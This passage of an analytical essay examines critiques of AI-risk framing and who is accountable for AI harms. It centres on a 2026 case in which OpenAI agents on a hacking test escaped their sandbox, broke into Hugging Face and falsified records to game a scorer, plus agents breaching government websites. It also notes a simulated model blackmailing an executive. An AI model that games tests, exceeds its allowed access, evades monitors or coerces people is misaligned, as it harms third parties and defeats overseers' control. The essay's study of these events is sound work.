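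Most of the controversy over the paper concerns its history of ideas. Gebru and Torres group seven movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, under the acronym TESCREAL and trace them to twentieth-century eugenics. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. The accountability argument doesn't depend on the label or the history, because a company could use talk of safety to avoid accountability whatever its founders had read. A warning could also be true even if eugenicists had been the first to give it. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views.

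In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues extend the charge to research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. They read 94 alignment papers and found that most never define "values". Researchers usually substitute preferences, for example by asking people which of two answers they like better. Smart and colleagues also write that presenting "misaligned" AI as a danger to human survival helps developers and deployers evade accountability. For this claim they rely on Gebru and Torres, not on their own survey. Three members of Smart's team work at Google or Google DeepMind, so some of the criticism comes from within the industry.

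### Whether anyone has to build AGI

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, takes a more moderate position. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to treating AGI as inevitable.

Loi and colleagues argue that once people make that assumption, they treat AGI as a fixed condition that every other policy has to fit, rather than as one possible outcome that a society could promote or avoid. The debate then narrows to how to align AGI, and people stop asking what kinds of AI they want, who should develop them and under what limits. Optimists make the same assumption as pessimists. Some expect AI to help invent fusion power, so they worry less about how much electricity it uses in the meantime.

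The paper also criticizes how longtermists, who think effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today, compare outcomes by multiplying each one's probability by its value. Suppose a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million then counts as saving a million lives, more than almost any hospital saves, and a higher population estimate raises that figure. Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities come from polling experts about something that has never happened, while this method works best with observed frequencies, like those of coin flips. They add that the calculation leaves out rights and dignity because they can't be quantified.

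This is a reasonable objection to longtermism, but a warning about AI doesn't have to count future generations. A 1% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people now alive amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, which is reason enough to worry. The 1% is still a guess, so the complaint about made-up probabilities applies here too.

Loi and colleagues also suspect that a focus on extinction suits AI companies because the risk won't cost them anything soon. Profits continue if AI remains controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. The pause letter doesn't fit this argument well, since six months without training would have cost the leading labs a good deal.

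Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, goes further in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy. Its subtitle calls AGI "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". Distraction means that regulators neglect other problems. Distortion means that even regulators who focus on AI may write bad rules because they have the wrong machine in mind. Calling AGI an illusion also commits Mueller to a view about what machines can become, whereas AlgorithmWatch's argument assumes only that nobody is obliged to build AGI.

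### Accidents that managers could have prevented

Other critics looked at how safety researchers define their field. In 2016 Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and five colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed five technical problems that researchers could start on immediately. They defined an accident as any case in which a designer had an objective in mind and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. They sorted accidents by where in the technical process something went wrong.

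Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems with real failures. One is "safe exploration", or how to keep a system from doing harm while it is still learning. Their examples are the Uber crash in Tempe and a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016. They argue that both companies were testing unfinished products on public roads and had to expect failures, so the issue was how well they had prepared for them.

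Uber's managers could check afterwards whether a safety driver had been watching the road, but they rarely did. Raji and Dobbe say that federal investigators declared Uber's poor safety culture the official cause of the crash. This overstates the finding, because the investigators listed the company's failings only as contributing factors.

The Florida case supports them better. Tesla's Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden it at any moment, so the car had what safety researchers call "safe interruptibility". But the driver had come to rely on Autopilot and was not ready to act. Investigators criticised how Tesla checked that drivers were paying attention. Although the override worked, it was useless because Tesla had not made sure that drivers would use it.

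Another problem on the list is "negative side effects", meaning harm that a system does on the way to its goal. Raji and Dobbe point out that a company may know about the harm and accept it. Netflix released customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations. Customers sued over their privacy, which they could do because American law protects video records unusually well. People with less legal protection, such as the badly paid workers who label disturbing images for training data, have no such remedy. None of these harms counts as an accident under the 2016 definition, because nothing unexpected happened.

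The third comparison concerns "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising a system when proper checks are too expensive to run often. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on IBM's Watson. Privacy laws prevented Watson from using patients' records, so it relied on guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to help, and no doctor trusted it enough to use it on real patients before the programme ended. Raji and Dobbe argue that the choice of task was part of the mistake. IBM had more success with Watson in genomics, where the data were plentiful and consistent.

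Raji and Dobbe conclude that AI safety research concentrates on the developer's control over a system and leaves out the organisations that deploy it. This is a fair description of the 2016 paper, though Amodei and his colleagues had presented it as a list of technical problems. Raji and Dobbe also grant that the paper's terms describe some of what went wrong. For example, a Tesla that could tell a truck from the sky would not have needed an alert driver to avoid hitting it. Leaving out the organisations does harm when people treat the list of technical problems as the whole of safety.

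*Unsafe at any AUC* argues from earlier disasters that safety takes constant upkeep and can't be solved once and for all. Its recommendations include senior jobs for safety staff, rewards for "curmudgeons" who look for faults, and honest reviews after near misses. Someone looking for faults at Railway might have noticed that the API lacked the website's undo period.

### Laws, purchases and police work

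Critics object to how governments write laws about AI, buy it and use it on their citizens. Brookings is concerned mainly with the wording of laws. Some legislative texts describe tools that "make" consequential decisions or perform tasks "normally requiring human intelligence". Brookings objects that this wording blurs the distinction between producing an output and deciding to use it.

Brookings would keep the verb "decide" for human or institutional acts with legal or material effects, and use verbs such as "score", "rank" and "classify" for the software. A law should specify which contractor runs a face-matching program, who developed it and what threshold counts as a match, rather than say that AI verifies someone's identity. Government contracts should be just as specific. A supplier learns more about the job from a contract that specifies the lighting and the acceptable error rate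 than from one that requires a system that can "see an apple".

This is good drafting advice, but the danger it addresses may be small. Brookings acknowledges that many US state laws already specify who must test and monitor a system. A law can describe a tool as making a decision and still place every duty on the organisation that uses it.

The advice also suits some systems better than others. When a benefits office refuses a claim because of a score, the office has made a decision, and a law can treat it as the office's. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent selected a command and the data were deleted with no human act in between. A law that recognised only human decisions would have to apply to the people who gave the agent access, which is perhaps what Brookings would want.

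A government buying AI can rely too much on the vendor's language. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to give people access to its archives because Anthropic claimed that its method made them "value-aligned", and nobody had independently evaluated that claim. If so, the Parliament accepted a technical-sounding word in place of an audit. The Parliament and the vendor are both responsible for that choice.

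States can also use AI to do harm deliberately. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, lists mass surveillance, military misuse and misuse by authoritarian governments among the dangers that talk of rogue AI might draw attention away from. Framing AI risk as a control problem fits these cases especially poorly. When the police use facial recognition to track protesters, the system does what its operators intend, and better control over it would only help them track more people.

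### How the word "tool" can protect a company

Critics who deny that AI systems are agents usually want to call them tools. That word does not by itself direct attention to the makers, because the obvious person to blame for harm caused by a tool is its user. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, describe how companies and public debate move responsibility onto individual users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing in 2025 that the company wanted to give adults a lot of freedom and trust them "to be responsible with the tool".

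Maitra and colleagues give other examples of responsibility being shifted to individuals. ChatGPT's makers print a line telling users to check important information, which makes users responsible for catching falsehoods that the makers know the system will produce. Companion apps remind lonely people that they are not talking to a person. Reports on AI's energy use give figures per query, which implies that the remedy is for each person to ask fewer questions. Maitra and colleagues don't excuse deliberate misuse, and they accept that a lawyer who submits invented cases deserves a penalty. But they worry that public debate has limited room, and they cite studies finding that blaming individuals crowded out demands for collective action in the climate debate.

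So dropping the language of autonomous agents could simply leave the public blaming users instead of machines, with the makers still out of view.

### Which objections depend on AI being weak?

Some of these arguments were stronger in 2023 than they are now. Richards and colleagues wrote that year that AI models were easily fooled and sometimes failed to make causal inferences. They argued that even if these faults disappeared, a superintelligent AI could hardly wipe out humanity, because it would depend on people for electricity and chips. They also argued that automating the whole economy would take a long time, and that each major step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

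Machines still depend on people for mines and power stations, so that part of the argument still counts somewhat against predictions of extinction. It counts much less against predictions of smaller harms. The PocketOS agent needed no factories, and it acted in nine seconds, which left no time for a checkpoint. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also used only software.

The table sorts the main objections by what they assume.

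| Objection | What it depends on | How more capable AI affects it |
|---|---|---|
| AI relies too much on people to threaten them (Richards and colleagues) | The limits of machines | Weakens it, most of all for attacks on software |
| AGI is an illusion (*Artificial General Intelligence*) | The limits of machines | Weakens it |
| "Scheme" and "want" imply agency that AI lacks (Brookings) | What "agency" means | Weakens it for agency in the thin sense; leaves open whether machines have intentions |
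| Nobody can properly test a system with no defined uses (Gebru and Torres) | How widely people use a system | Strengthens it |
| Building AGI is a choice (Loi and colleagues) | Who decides | Leaves it intact |
| Talk of safety protects companies that profit from unsafe products (Gebru and Torres) | Who profits, and how audiences react | Leaves it intact |
| Organisations could have prevented the accident (Raji and Dobbe) | Who could have acted | Leaves it intact while people still control access and supervision |

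The 2023 statement makes more than one kind of objection. It calls the letter's digital minds "imagined", which looks less plausible now if it means that AI systems can do little by themselves, but more defensible if it means that nobody has shown them to be conscious. The claim that people and corporations cause the harms by deploying these systems doesn't depend on either reading.

An objection can survive advances in AI and still be wrong. Whether talk of safety protects companies depends on how the public and regulators respond to it, which no advance in AI will settle. Raji and Dobbe's argument also has a limit. It works as long as somebody could have withheld access or stopped the system in time. If a system could reliably get around such barriers, it would be harder to say what its deployer should have done, though its makers would still have to explain why they released it.

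Critics have partly adjusted to the new systems. AlgorithmWatch's 2025 paper calls today's models "highly capable" and gives this as a reason to govern them urgently. In 2026 Smart and colleagues listed unauthorised actions by AI agents as a harm, alongside toxic speech and false statements. But they also repeat the argument that designers know how their models are structured because they built them, so professing ignorance is a form of mysticism. This argument confuses two kinds of knowledge, because an engineer can know exactly how a network is put together and still be unable to predict which command it will send.

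Eryk Salvaggio, who rejects the idea that models "go rogue", argues that acknowledging AI's progress strengthens the criticism. There is a good case for this view, since a company that markets an agent as able to work without supervision has little excuse for failing to plan for what the agent might do on its own.

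## Who was responsible when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on the test. The case is simpler in one respect than the PocketOS deletion, where a small firm and its vendors could all blame each other. Here OpenAI was both maker and deployer, since it had built the models, chosen the test and was running the machines. Flaws in other companies' software played a part, but OpenAI accepted that the incident should never have happened. People have since argued about how to describe the incident and what each description leaves out.

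### What OpenAI and the press called it

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in, but did not know whose it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that the models were its own and described them as "hyperfocused" on the test and willing to go to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. OpenAI's fuller account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), called the incident a "warning shot" and said that AI agents without proper safeguards can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

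That phrase is accurate, since nobody at OpenAI told a model to attack Hugging Face. But in the same sentence, OpenAI mentions missing safeguards without saying who left them off. Further down the post, it writes that "we did not extend" the protections on its public products to all internal tests. People who see only the famous phrase don't learn that OpenAI made that decision.

Headline writers went further in presenting the AI as acting on its own. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, quotes a BBC headline that began "OpenAI says its AI went rogue", although OpenAI's first statement does not contain the word "rogue". Fortune (2026) wrote of a "multistep plot of its own creation". Others avoided such language. Axios' plain headline, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), names the company. Australia's cyber defence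 agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), wrote about "testing conducted by OpenAI", which presents the break-in as something that happened during the company's work. The journalist Casey Newton attributed the attack to the company most directly, calling it "OpenAI's cyberattack against Hugging Face" in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

In September the Associated Press, whose style many newsrooms follow, warned journalists against describing AI as if it were human. Anika Collier Navaroli quotes the guidance in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026). The AP wrote that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", and that reporters should explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. Navaroli agrees, and adds that reporters who repeat a company's description of its product as human-like help hide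 the flaws that people designed into it.

She illustrates the point with a child in her family who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by working out that the password was a surname and a room number. Nobody would say that the child had escaped containment. This is a good argument against using a word as dramatic as "rogue", but a poor one for the AP's first sentence, because the child wanted something and worked out how to get it. The comparison supports the version of the critique that accepts that the AI acted as an agent and asks about the people responsible for it.

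Removing human-like verbs can also make an event sound milder than it was. When OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had meddled with American government websites, CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) still described them as "going rogue". The AP's own story, which SecurityWeek ran as *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026), didn't use the word "rogue". Its summary described the agents as interacting with the sites "in unexpected ways", which could also mean a harmless malfunction. The most informative headline was DiMolfetta's (2026), *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*. "Tried to hack" attributes an aim to software, but the public learns much more from it about what OpenAI has to explain.

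### The decisions on record

Nearly everything known about the human side comes from OpenAI, much of it from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. These are the decisions that matter most:

- OpenAI reduced the safeguards. The test measures the most that a model can do, so the company ran it without the filters that stop its public products from helping with attacks. It also left out the standing instructions and automatic reviews that go with those products. It had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and used them on most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests.
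- It set tasks that may have had no solution. The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves during the incident.
- It did not act on early signs. On 8 May an agent with an ordinary spreadsheet task couldn't open the files it needed and tried to get onto the internet, which it was not supposed to reach. Within days, agents that should have been working alone were leaving each other notes. A team inside OpenAI saw signs of both behaviours in late May, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know how much the notes mattered, or even that the agents had a message board.
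- It let a test continue after an alarm. On 27 June a security tool flagged odd activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and to the agents' notes, and the people on call advised that the run need not stop.
- It started again quickly. The agents' activity crashed an internal system on 4 July. OpenAI took the system offline, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.
- It missed the break-in for days. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out. OpenAI's own alarm went off on the 19th, and on the 20th the company made the connection.

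The spreadsheet task is the most damaging evidence against OpenAI. It had nothing to do with hacking and came two months before the break-in, so OpenAI had a warning that its agents might exceed their limits whenever a task proved impossible. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Nissenbaum's problem of many hands also applies within OpenAI. One team knew about the notes in May, other staff learned of them in June, and the people in charge in July had incomplete information. Blaming whoever was on call on 27 June would make them a crumple zone. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who may stop a run. If those rules were unclear before, the people who should have written them are better candidates for blame than the people on shift.

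### Salvaggio's argument from these decisions

Eryk Salvaggio makes the critics' case in *Models Don't Go Rogue*, a Cybernetic Forests essay that Navaroli recommends to journalists. He points out that OpenAI switched off the models' safety mechanisms, gave them tasks with no answer and no way to quit, and left open a connection so that they could install software. He calls this "less 'rogue,' more 'off leash.'" Salvaggio agrees that nobody ordered an attack on Hugging Face. But he argues that a company that trains a model to find security flaws should expect it to find some and prepare for that, which he thinks OpenAI did not do.

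Salvaggio also objects to how reports counted the agents involved. Nearly all of the roughly 1,200 agents that took part in the discussions were copies of one model, so the number makes them sound more independent than they were. They had the same training and therefore tended to make the same mistakes. He calls them a "stochastic flock", after the parrots in Bender and Gebru's 2021 paper. He thinks they were persistent because of how they were trained. Engineers reward models for text that ends in an answer someone can check, and longer text reaches one more often, so the models learn to keep going. Accounts that describe the technology but omit the people who built it present what he calls a "system from nowhere".

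Some of this is overstated. OpenAI did not switch off every safety mechanism, since it kept the isolated environment and the models kept whatever restraint they had learned in training. There was also some monitoring of the run, though Salvaggio writes that there was none. OpenAI did not run the monitors that would have helped most, but other tools raised alarms on 27 June and 5 July. The alarms arguably make things worse for OpenAI, because it has less excuse for carrying on after a warning than it would have had without one.

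Salvaggio's phrase "off leash" fits the facts better than his account of text prediction. A dog off its leash acts on its own, but its owner is still responsible if it bites someone. The essay's main argument therefore doesn't depend on the claim that the models lack minds, and Salvaggio himself says that what they do is worth worrying about.

### What the outside investigators found

Two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions. They published their findings, including their account of the causes, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

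ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken in the way the task requires. An agent given one of these tasks would search widely for a way to cheat and might find notes from other agents in the same position. The agents then pooled their efforts, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scoring system would also check how they reached those answers, so they began looking for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

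The agents were mistaken, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. They could have handed in their answers days earlier and passed. OpenAI's first statement had said that the agents broke in to get the solutions. In METR's account, the break-in looks more like a huge effort based on a misunderstanding than a clever theft.

According to the investigators, OpenAI instructed each agent to use one specified flaw in the target program and warned that any other method would fail. The attack therefore went beyond their instructions. Many agents noted in their written reasoning that it was out of bounds. One, which Salvaggio quotes from the report, continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the agents then active on the message board joined it.

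Salvaggio is right that the agents were copies, but they did not all act the same way. A few refused, though they had the same reduced safeguards as the rest. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and another that decided, "We should not." METR describes another agent that dropped a risky experiment because the likely gain was smaller than the danger to its own task. The models were agents in the thin sense, whatever such text shows about minds.

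Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, notes that although the agents tried to falsify records of their work, they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people (Greenblatt, 2026). They were trying to fool an automatic scorer, which counts against the more sinister readings.

These findings cover only the agents, because OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked, and how OpenAI had handled the incident. OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public. METR's staff disclose these limits, and write that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, which affected some of their judgement calls. They also had to rely on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the records, and copies of that model had carried out about 5% of the activity.

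So OpenAI let outsiders examine its models but reviewed its own conduct itself. This supports the critics better than headlines about rogue AI do, because the focus on the system's behaviour determined what independent people were allowed to look at. It doesn't show that studying the behaviour was a mistake, since METR's finding about impossible tasks implicates the people who set them.

### Alexander and Newton reply

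Scott Alexander wrote his response before the August reports came out. He first lists what he calls mitigating factors. The models were taking a hacking test, which naturally suggests hacking. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual guardrails, and some experts thought it had botched the test environment. AI systems had also been cheating on tests for years, so none of this was very new. He then argues that people who conclude that the AI merely did as it was told have missed the point, because "that's how misalignment was always going to work!"

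Alexander's example is the paperclip maximiser, an old thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips. That AI also follows its instruction, but in a way its makers never intended, and Alexander counts this as misalignment. He argues that the problem has appeared now because of a change in how models are trained. For several years, sceptics argued that language models had no goals and only imitated human text, so a model that imitated a nice person would be nice. Others predicted that this would change once companies trained models to complete long tasks, because the training would reward whatever led to success. Alexander calls the Hugging Face break-in a "textbook-perfect" case of this.

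Later evidence mostly supports his argument. He had assumed that OpenAI's instructions did not mention hacking other companies, but they ruled out every method except one. The agents therefore disobeyed, though his argument would hold even if they had not. He also chooses his words more carefully than the headline writers, borrowing Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as these did, and a true rogue AI that has left its maker's servers and is working to evade human control.

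Salvaggio also cites the reduced guardrails and the leaky test environment on Alexander's list, but he treats them as the charge against OpenAI, while Alexander calls them mitigating. Both are right, because Alexander is judging the model and Salvaggio is judging the company. If OpenAI removed the guardrails, the break-in is weaker evidence of how the model would behave with them on, and stronger evidence of how careful OpenAI was. The two writers disagree much less about the facts than their titles suggest. Alexander says little about who should answer for the harm, apart from wondering whether OpenAI owned up only because the police were already investigating.

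Casey Newton does address it, in a column answering three arguments from the hostile response to his Bluesky posts about the incident. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. To those who called the break-in a marketing stunt, he replies that a company gains little from showing that it can't control its product and didn't notice the break-in for days. Others told him that only the prompt had intent, not the models. Newton says he used to see value in avoiding human-like language, because attributing intentions to a model can absolve the people who built it. But he thinks labs can be responsible for what their models do without fully controlling them. To those who said the models were only repeating hacker stories from their training data, he answers that a victim won't much care where the idea came from, and that people should worry more if science fiction can come true this way.

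Newton is persuasive against people who see nothing to worry about. He has less to say to a critic like Salvaggio, who does worry and wants to know why the company left the model alone. But even there the two are close, because Newton describes both the firm's neglect and the models' initiative. He writes that OpenAI "essentially left its models unattended for days on end" and that they then broke into another company. His account supports the critics' claim that people can describe the technical danger without leaving out the decision-makers. It also shows that they can do so while still describing the models as agents.

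According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called the break-in the first cyber attack by an autonomous agent. He then asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, and for the details of the attack so others could study them.

### Changing one side at a time

Salvaggio attributes the break-in to the company's decisions, and Alexander attributes it to the model's tendencies. One way to test these explanations is to change either the decisions or the tendencies, hold the other fixed, and see whether the harm still happens. Nobody can rerun the July 2026 break-in, but OpenAI later did some experiments that come close to this test.

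| Only this changes | Does the break-in still happen? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops the tests after the June alarm and keeps them stopped | No | The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that began on or after 7 July |
| OpenAI runs its current monitors on the tests | Probably not, if staff act on the alert | OpenAI says they would have alerted its security team over a day before the break-in |
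| OpenAI runs the models with the setup it uses for ChatGPT | Much less likely | In OpenAI's later tests, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold |
| OpenAI leaves out the 198 unsolved tasks | Perhaps not, or on a smaller scale | They made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed, but other tasks can prove impossible by accident, as in May |
| The models stop when they can't finish a task within the rules | No | A few agents did refuse, under the same conditions |

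The first four rows change only what OpenAI decided, and the last changes only how the models behave. Either kind of change would probably have prevented the break-in. Because the break-in depended on both the company's decisions and the models' tendencies, critics can't dismiss the tendencies as a distraction, and safety researchers can't treat the decisions as background.

OpenAI's figures deserve some caution because it has the most to gain from showing that its products are safer than its experiments. It did not name the model in which it measured the hundredfold drop, and it had already locked away the research model that led the attack. The second row covers its current monitors, which may be better than those it had in July. An alert also doesn't stop a run by itself. Staff received one on 27 June, looked into it and let the run continue.

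Some rows are also stronger evidence of blame than others. OpenAI had a reason to reduce the safeguards, because a test can't measure how well a model attacks if the model refuses to. That reason didn't apply to the monitors, which would have watched the models without restricting them, so leaving them off is harder to excuse.

As for the last row, the models did not choose their own training. OpenAI found that one training run behind the research model had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, and it thinks the habit of leaving notes grew out of training other agents to work together. So the models' tendencies lead back to the company as well, though by a different route. OpenAI could have turned on a monitor in an afternoon. It could not have made its models reliably give up on impossible tasks so easily, having already put a lot of work into preventing cheating without success. Since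 moral responsibility depends partly on what someone could control, OpenAI is more to blame for the monitors than for the tendencies. It is accountable for both, because no one else was in a position to change either. (Whether it broke the law is another matter, since hacking offences usually require intent.)

The hundredfold drop is a problem for the test. If a model is a hundred times less likely to attack things under a different setup, its "tendency" to attack depends partly on the setup. The two sides of the table are then not fully separate, and Alexander's explanation has to include some of Salvaggio's facts.

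### Australia and the United States

Alexander had asked how many similar incidents people outside the companies had never heard about. On 23 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed one. He said an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for data on Medicare, the public health insurance system, on 18 June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The agent reached both public and non-public data, according to The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*, but *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that it did not reach individuals' medical records. OpenAI's agents had also got into the systems of Victoria's health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau.

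The Medicare agent was researching public spending on medicines during an internal OpenAI exercise, not taking a hacking test, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). This changes the result of the counterfactual test, because hacking tasks with no solution can't explain a break-in by an agent that had no hacking task. Salvaggio's point about training a model to find flaws and then setting it loose on them therefore explains less here. The tendency to go out of bounds in pursuit of an answer, which Alexander stresses, was present in both cases. So were more general human decisions, since OpenAI had given agents live internet access and was not watching them closely enough. It has since cut off live access in these research settings, and says its present monitors would have caught the Australian intrusions.

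The American incidents, which OpenAI disclosed two days after Albanese spoke, were less serious. Its agents tried and failed to break into the Department of Education's website. They also accessed data from the Census Bureau and, without permission from the people training them, copied data that the Securities and Exchange Commission had already made public. All this took place without the company's knowledge, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026). Sam Altman said that OpenAI was still reviewing how its agents had used the internet. Anthropic had also disclosed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, which it didn't name. Since agents from two companies behaved this way, one firm's carelessness can't be the whole explanation, though both firms may have been careless in similar ways.

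In the Australian case, only people were responsible for what happened after OpenAI discovered the intrusions. In *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, Hall (2026) describes the agent as "secretly" accessing health care records. OpenAI was also unaware of the intrusions until mid-August, but it then waited until 10 September to notify Medicare. Albanese complained that it had only sent an email to a general government inbox. The company explained that it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a full account. On 29 September it apologised, said that it should have shared its early findings sooner, and promised to send its chief strategy officer to appear before the Australian Parliament.

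## Does describing AI as an agent change whom people blame?

The BBC's headline about the Hugging Face break-in described an AI going rogue, while Casey Newton called the same event OpenAI's cyberattack. Critics expect people who read the BBC's version to blame OpenAI less. Psychologists have tested similar predictions, usually by giving people a short invented story, called a vignette, and asking who deserves the blame. Some experimenters change only the story's wording. Others change its facts, for example by replacing a human culprit with a machine or giving the machine more freedom. Experiments that change the facts reveal less about language, because readers may be responding to the different event rather than the wording.

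### Changing only the words

In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait made with machine learning for $432,500. The French art collective behind the portrait told reporters that an artificial intelligence had created art. The collective kept all the money, although it had apparently reused code by Robbie Barrat, a young programmer.

Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, based an experiment on the sale, with about 320 people recruited online. Participants read about an AI-generated artwork that either sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law and brought a fine. One version described the AI as a tool used by a human artist, and the other described it as the artist, with human-like qualities. Participants then rated how responsible the AI and each of the people involved were.

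Readers of the second version held the human artist less responsible, and held both the AI and the technologist who had written the learning algorithm more responsible. The published test statistics imply effects of roughly 0.3 standard deviations for the AI, 0.4 for the artist and 0.35 for the technologist. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. When participants divided $400,000 in earnings or fines among the humans, the shift from artist to technologist was larger, at about 0.6 for the artist and 0.5 for the technologist.

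So the wording moved responsibility from the person who had worked with the machine to the person who had invented the method, rather than reducing it for people as a group. Critics would have predicted the decrease for the first person but not the increase for the second. OpenAI had both roles in the Hugging Face case, and the experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger for such a company. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the second version also described the AI as acting independently, so readers may have responded to what it did as well as to the human-like words.

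In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) kept the facts closer to constant. Their story was about "Dr. A.I.", a program that recommended a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several patients were hospitalized and one died. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error". In the other, the program generated the recommendation, and the opening sentences focused on the company. The 122 students in the final sample rated the responsibility of the company, the AI and the patients from 1 to 100.

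The average ratings hardly differed. The company scored 72 when the AI was described as an agent and 69 when it was described as an instrument, while the AI scored about 50 and 49. Petersen and Almor argue that averages are a poor guide here because the ratings bunched at 0, 50 and 100, so they used a regression model that also accounted for each student's experience with AI. In that model, students in the agent condition held the company less responsible, as critics would expect. But that effect was stronger among students with more AI experience, while only those with less experience held the AI more responsible. If blame had simply moved from the company to the AI, the same students should have blamed the company less and the AI more. The result is too fragile to support a strong conclusion, particularly since the company's raw average was slightly higher in the agent condition.

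The largest recent test, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), found almost no effect. In the study, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages of ordinary explanatory writing about either language models or recommendation systems. The researchers had edited each text into two versions. For example, one described recommender systems as "smart engines" that make predictions, and the other described algorithms that companies use to make predictions. This closely matches the rewriting that Brookings and other critics ask for.

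Before and after reading, participants saw short scenarios in which an AI system did some harm, such as a restaurant chatbot giving the wrong opening hours. They ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI from most to least responsible. Hou and colleagues analysed the rankings with Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. For all three parties, the combined results favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference. The wording could still have a small effect, which might build up over years of headlines. Because the scenarios were separate from the reading, the study tested whether wording changes people's general attitudes. It didn't test what happens when the report of the harm itself presents the AI as the culprit.

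Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people a packet of warnings about AI, including excerpts on catastrophic risks and on a model that blackmailed an executive in a simulation. This comes closer than any change of verbs to testing the control-problem framing itself. The packet made readers much gloomier about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. But it did not noticeably change where they ranked developers, and the data favoured "little or no change" by about three to one. There was no comparison group for this part, and a ranking can't reveal whether people became angrier with everyone at once. Still, these readers had just spent a session on the dangers of uncontrollable AI and did not let its makers off. (Whether such warnings draw attention away from present harms is a separate matter.)

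### Is blame a fixed sum?

In making their prediction, critics usually assume that any blame people place on the AI reduces the blame they would otherwise place on the firm. Whether an experiment appears to confirm this can depend on how researchers ask about blame.

Suppose a chatbot harms someone and a reader rates how much she blames each party from 0 to 100. After a story that describes the chatbot as a tool, she gives the firm 80, the user 40 and the AI 0. After a story that describes it as an agent, she gives the AI 60 but still gives the firm 80 and the user 40. Describing the chatbot as an agent led her to blame the AI without blaming the firm any less.

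If the experimenter had instead told her to divide 100 points, and she had kept the same proportions, the firm's share would have been 67 points after the first story (80 out of 120) and 44 after the second (80 out of 180). The firm would seem to have escaped a third of its blame, even though she had rated it 80 both times. The agent wording would have protected the firm only if her separate rating of it had fallen, say from 80 to 50.

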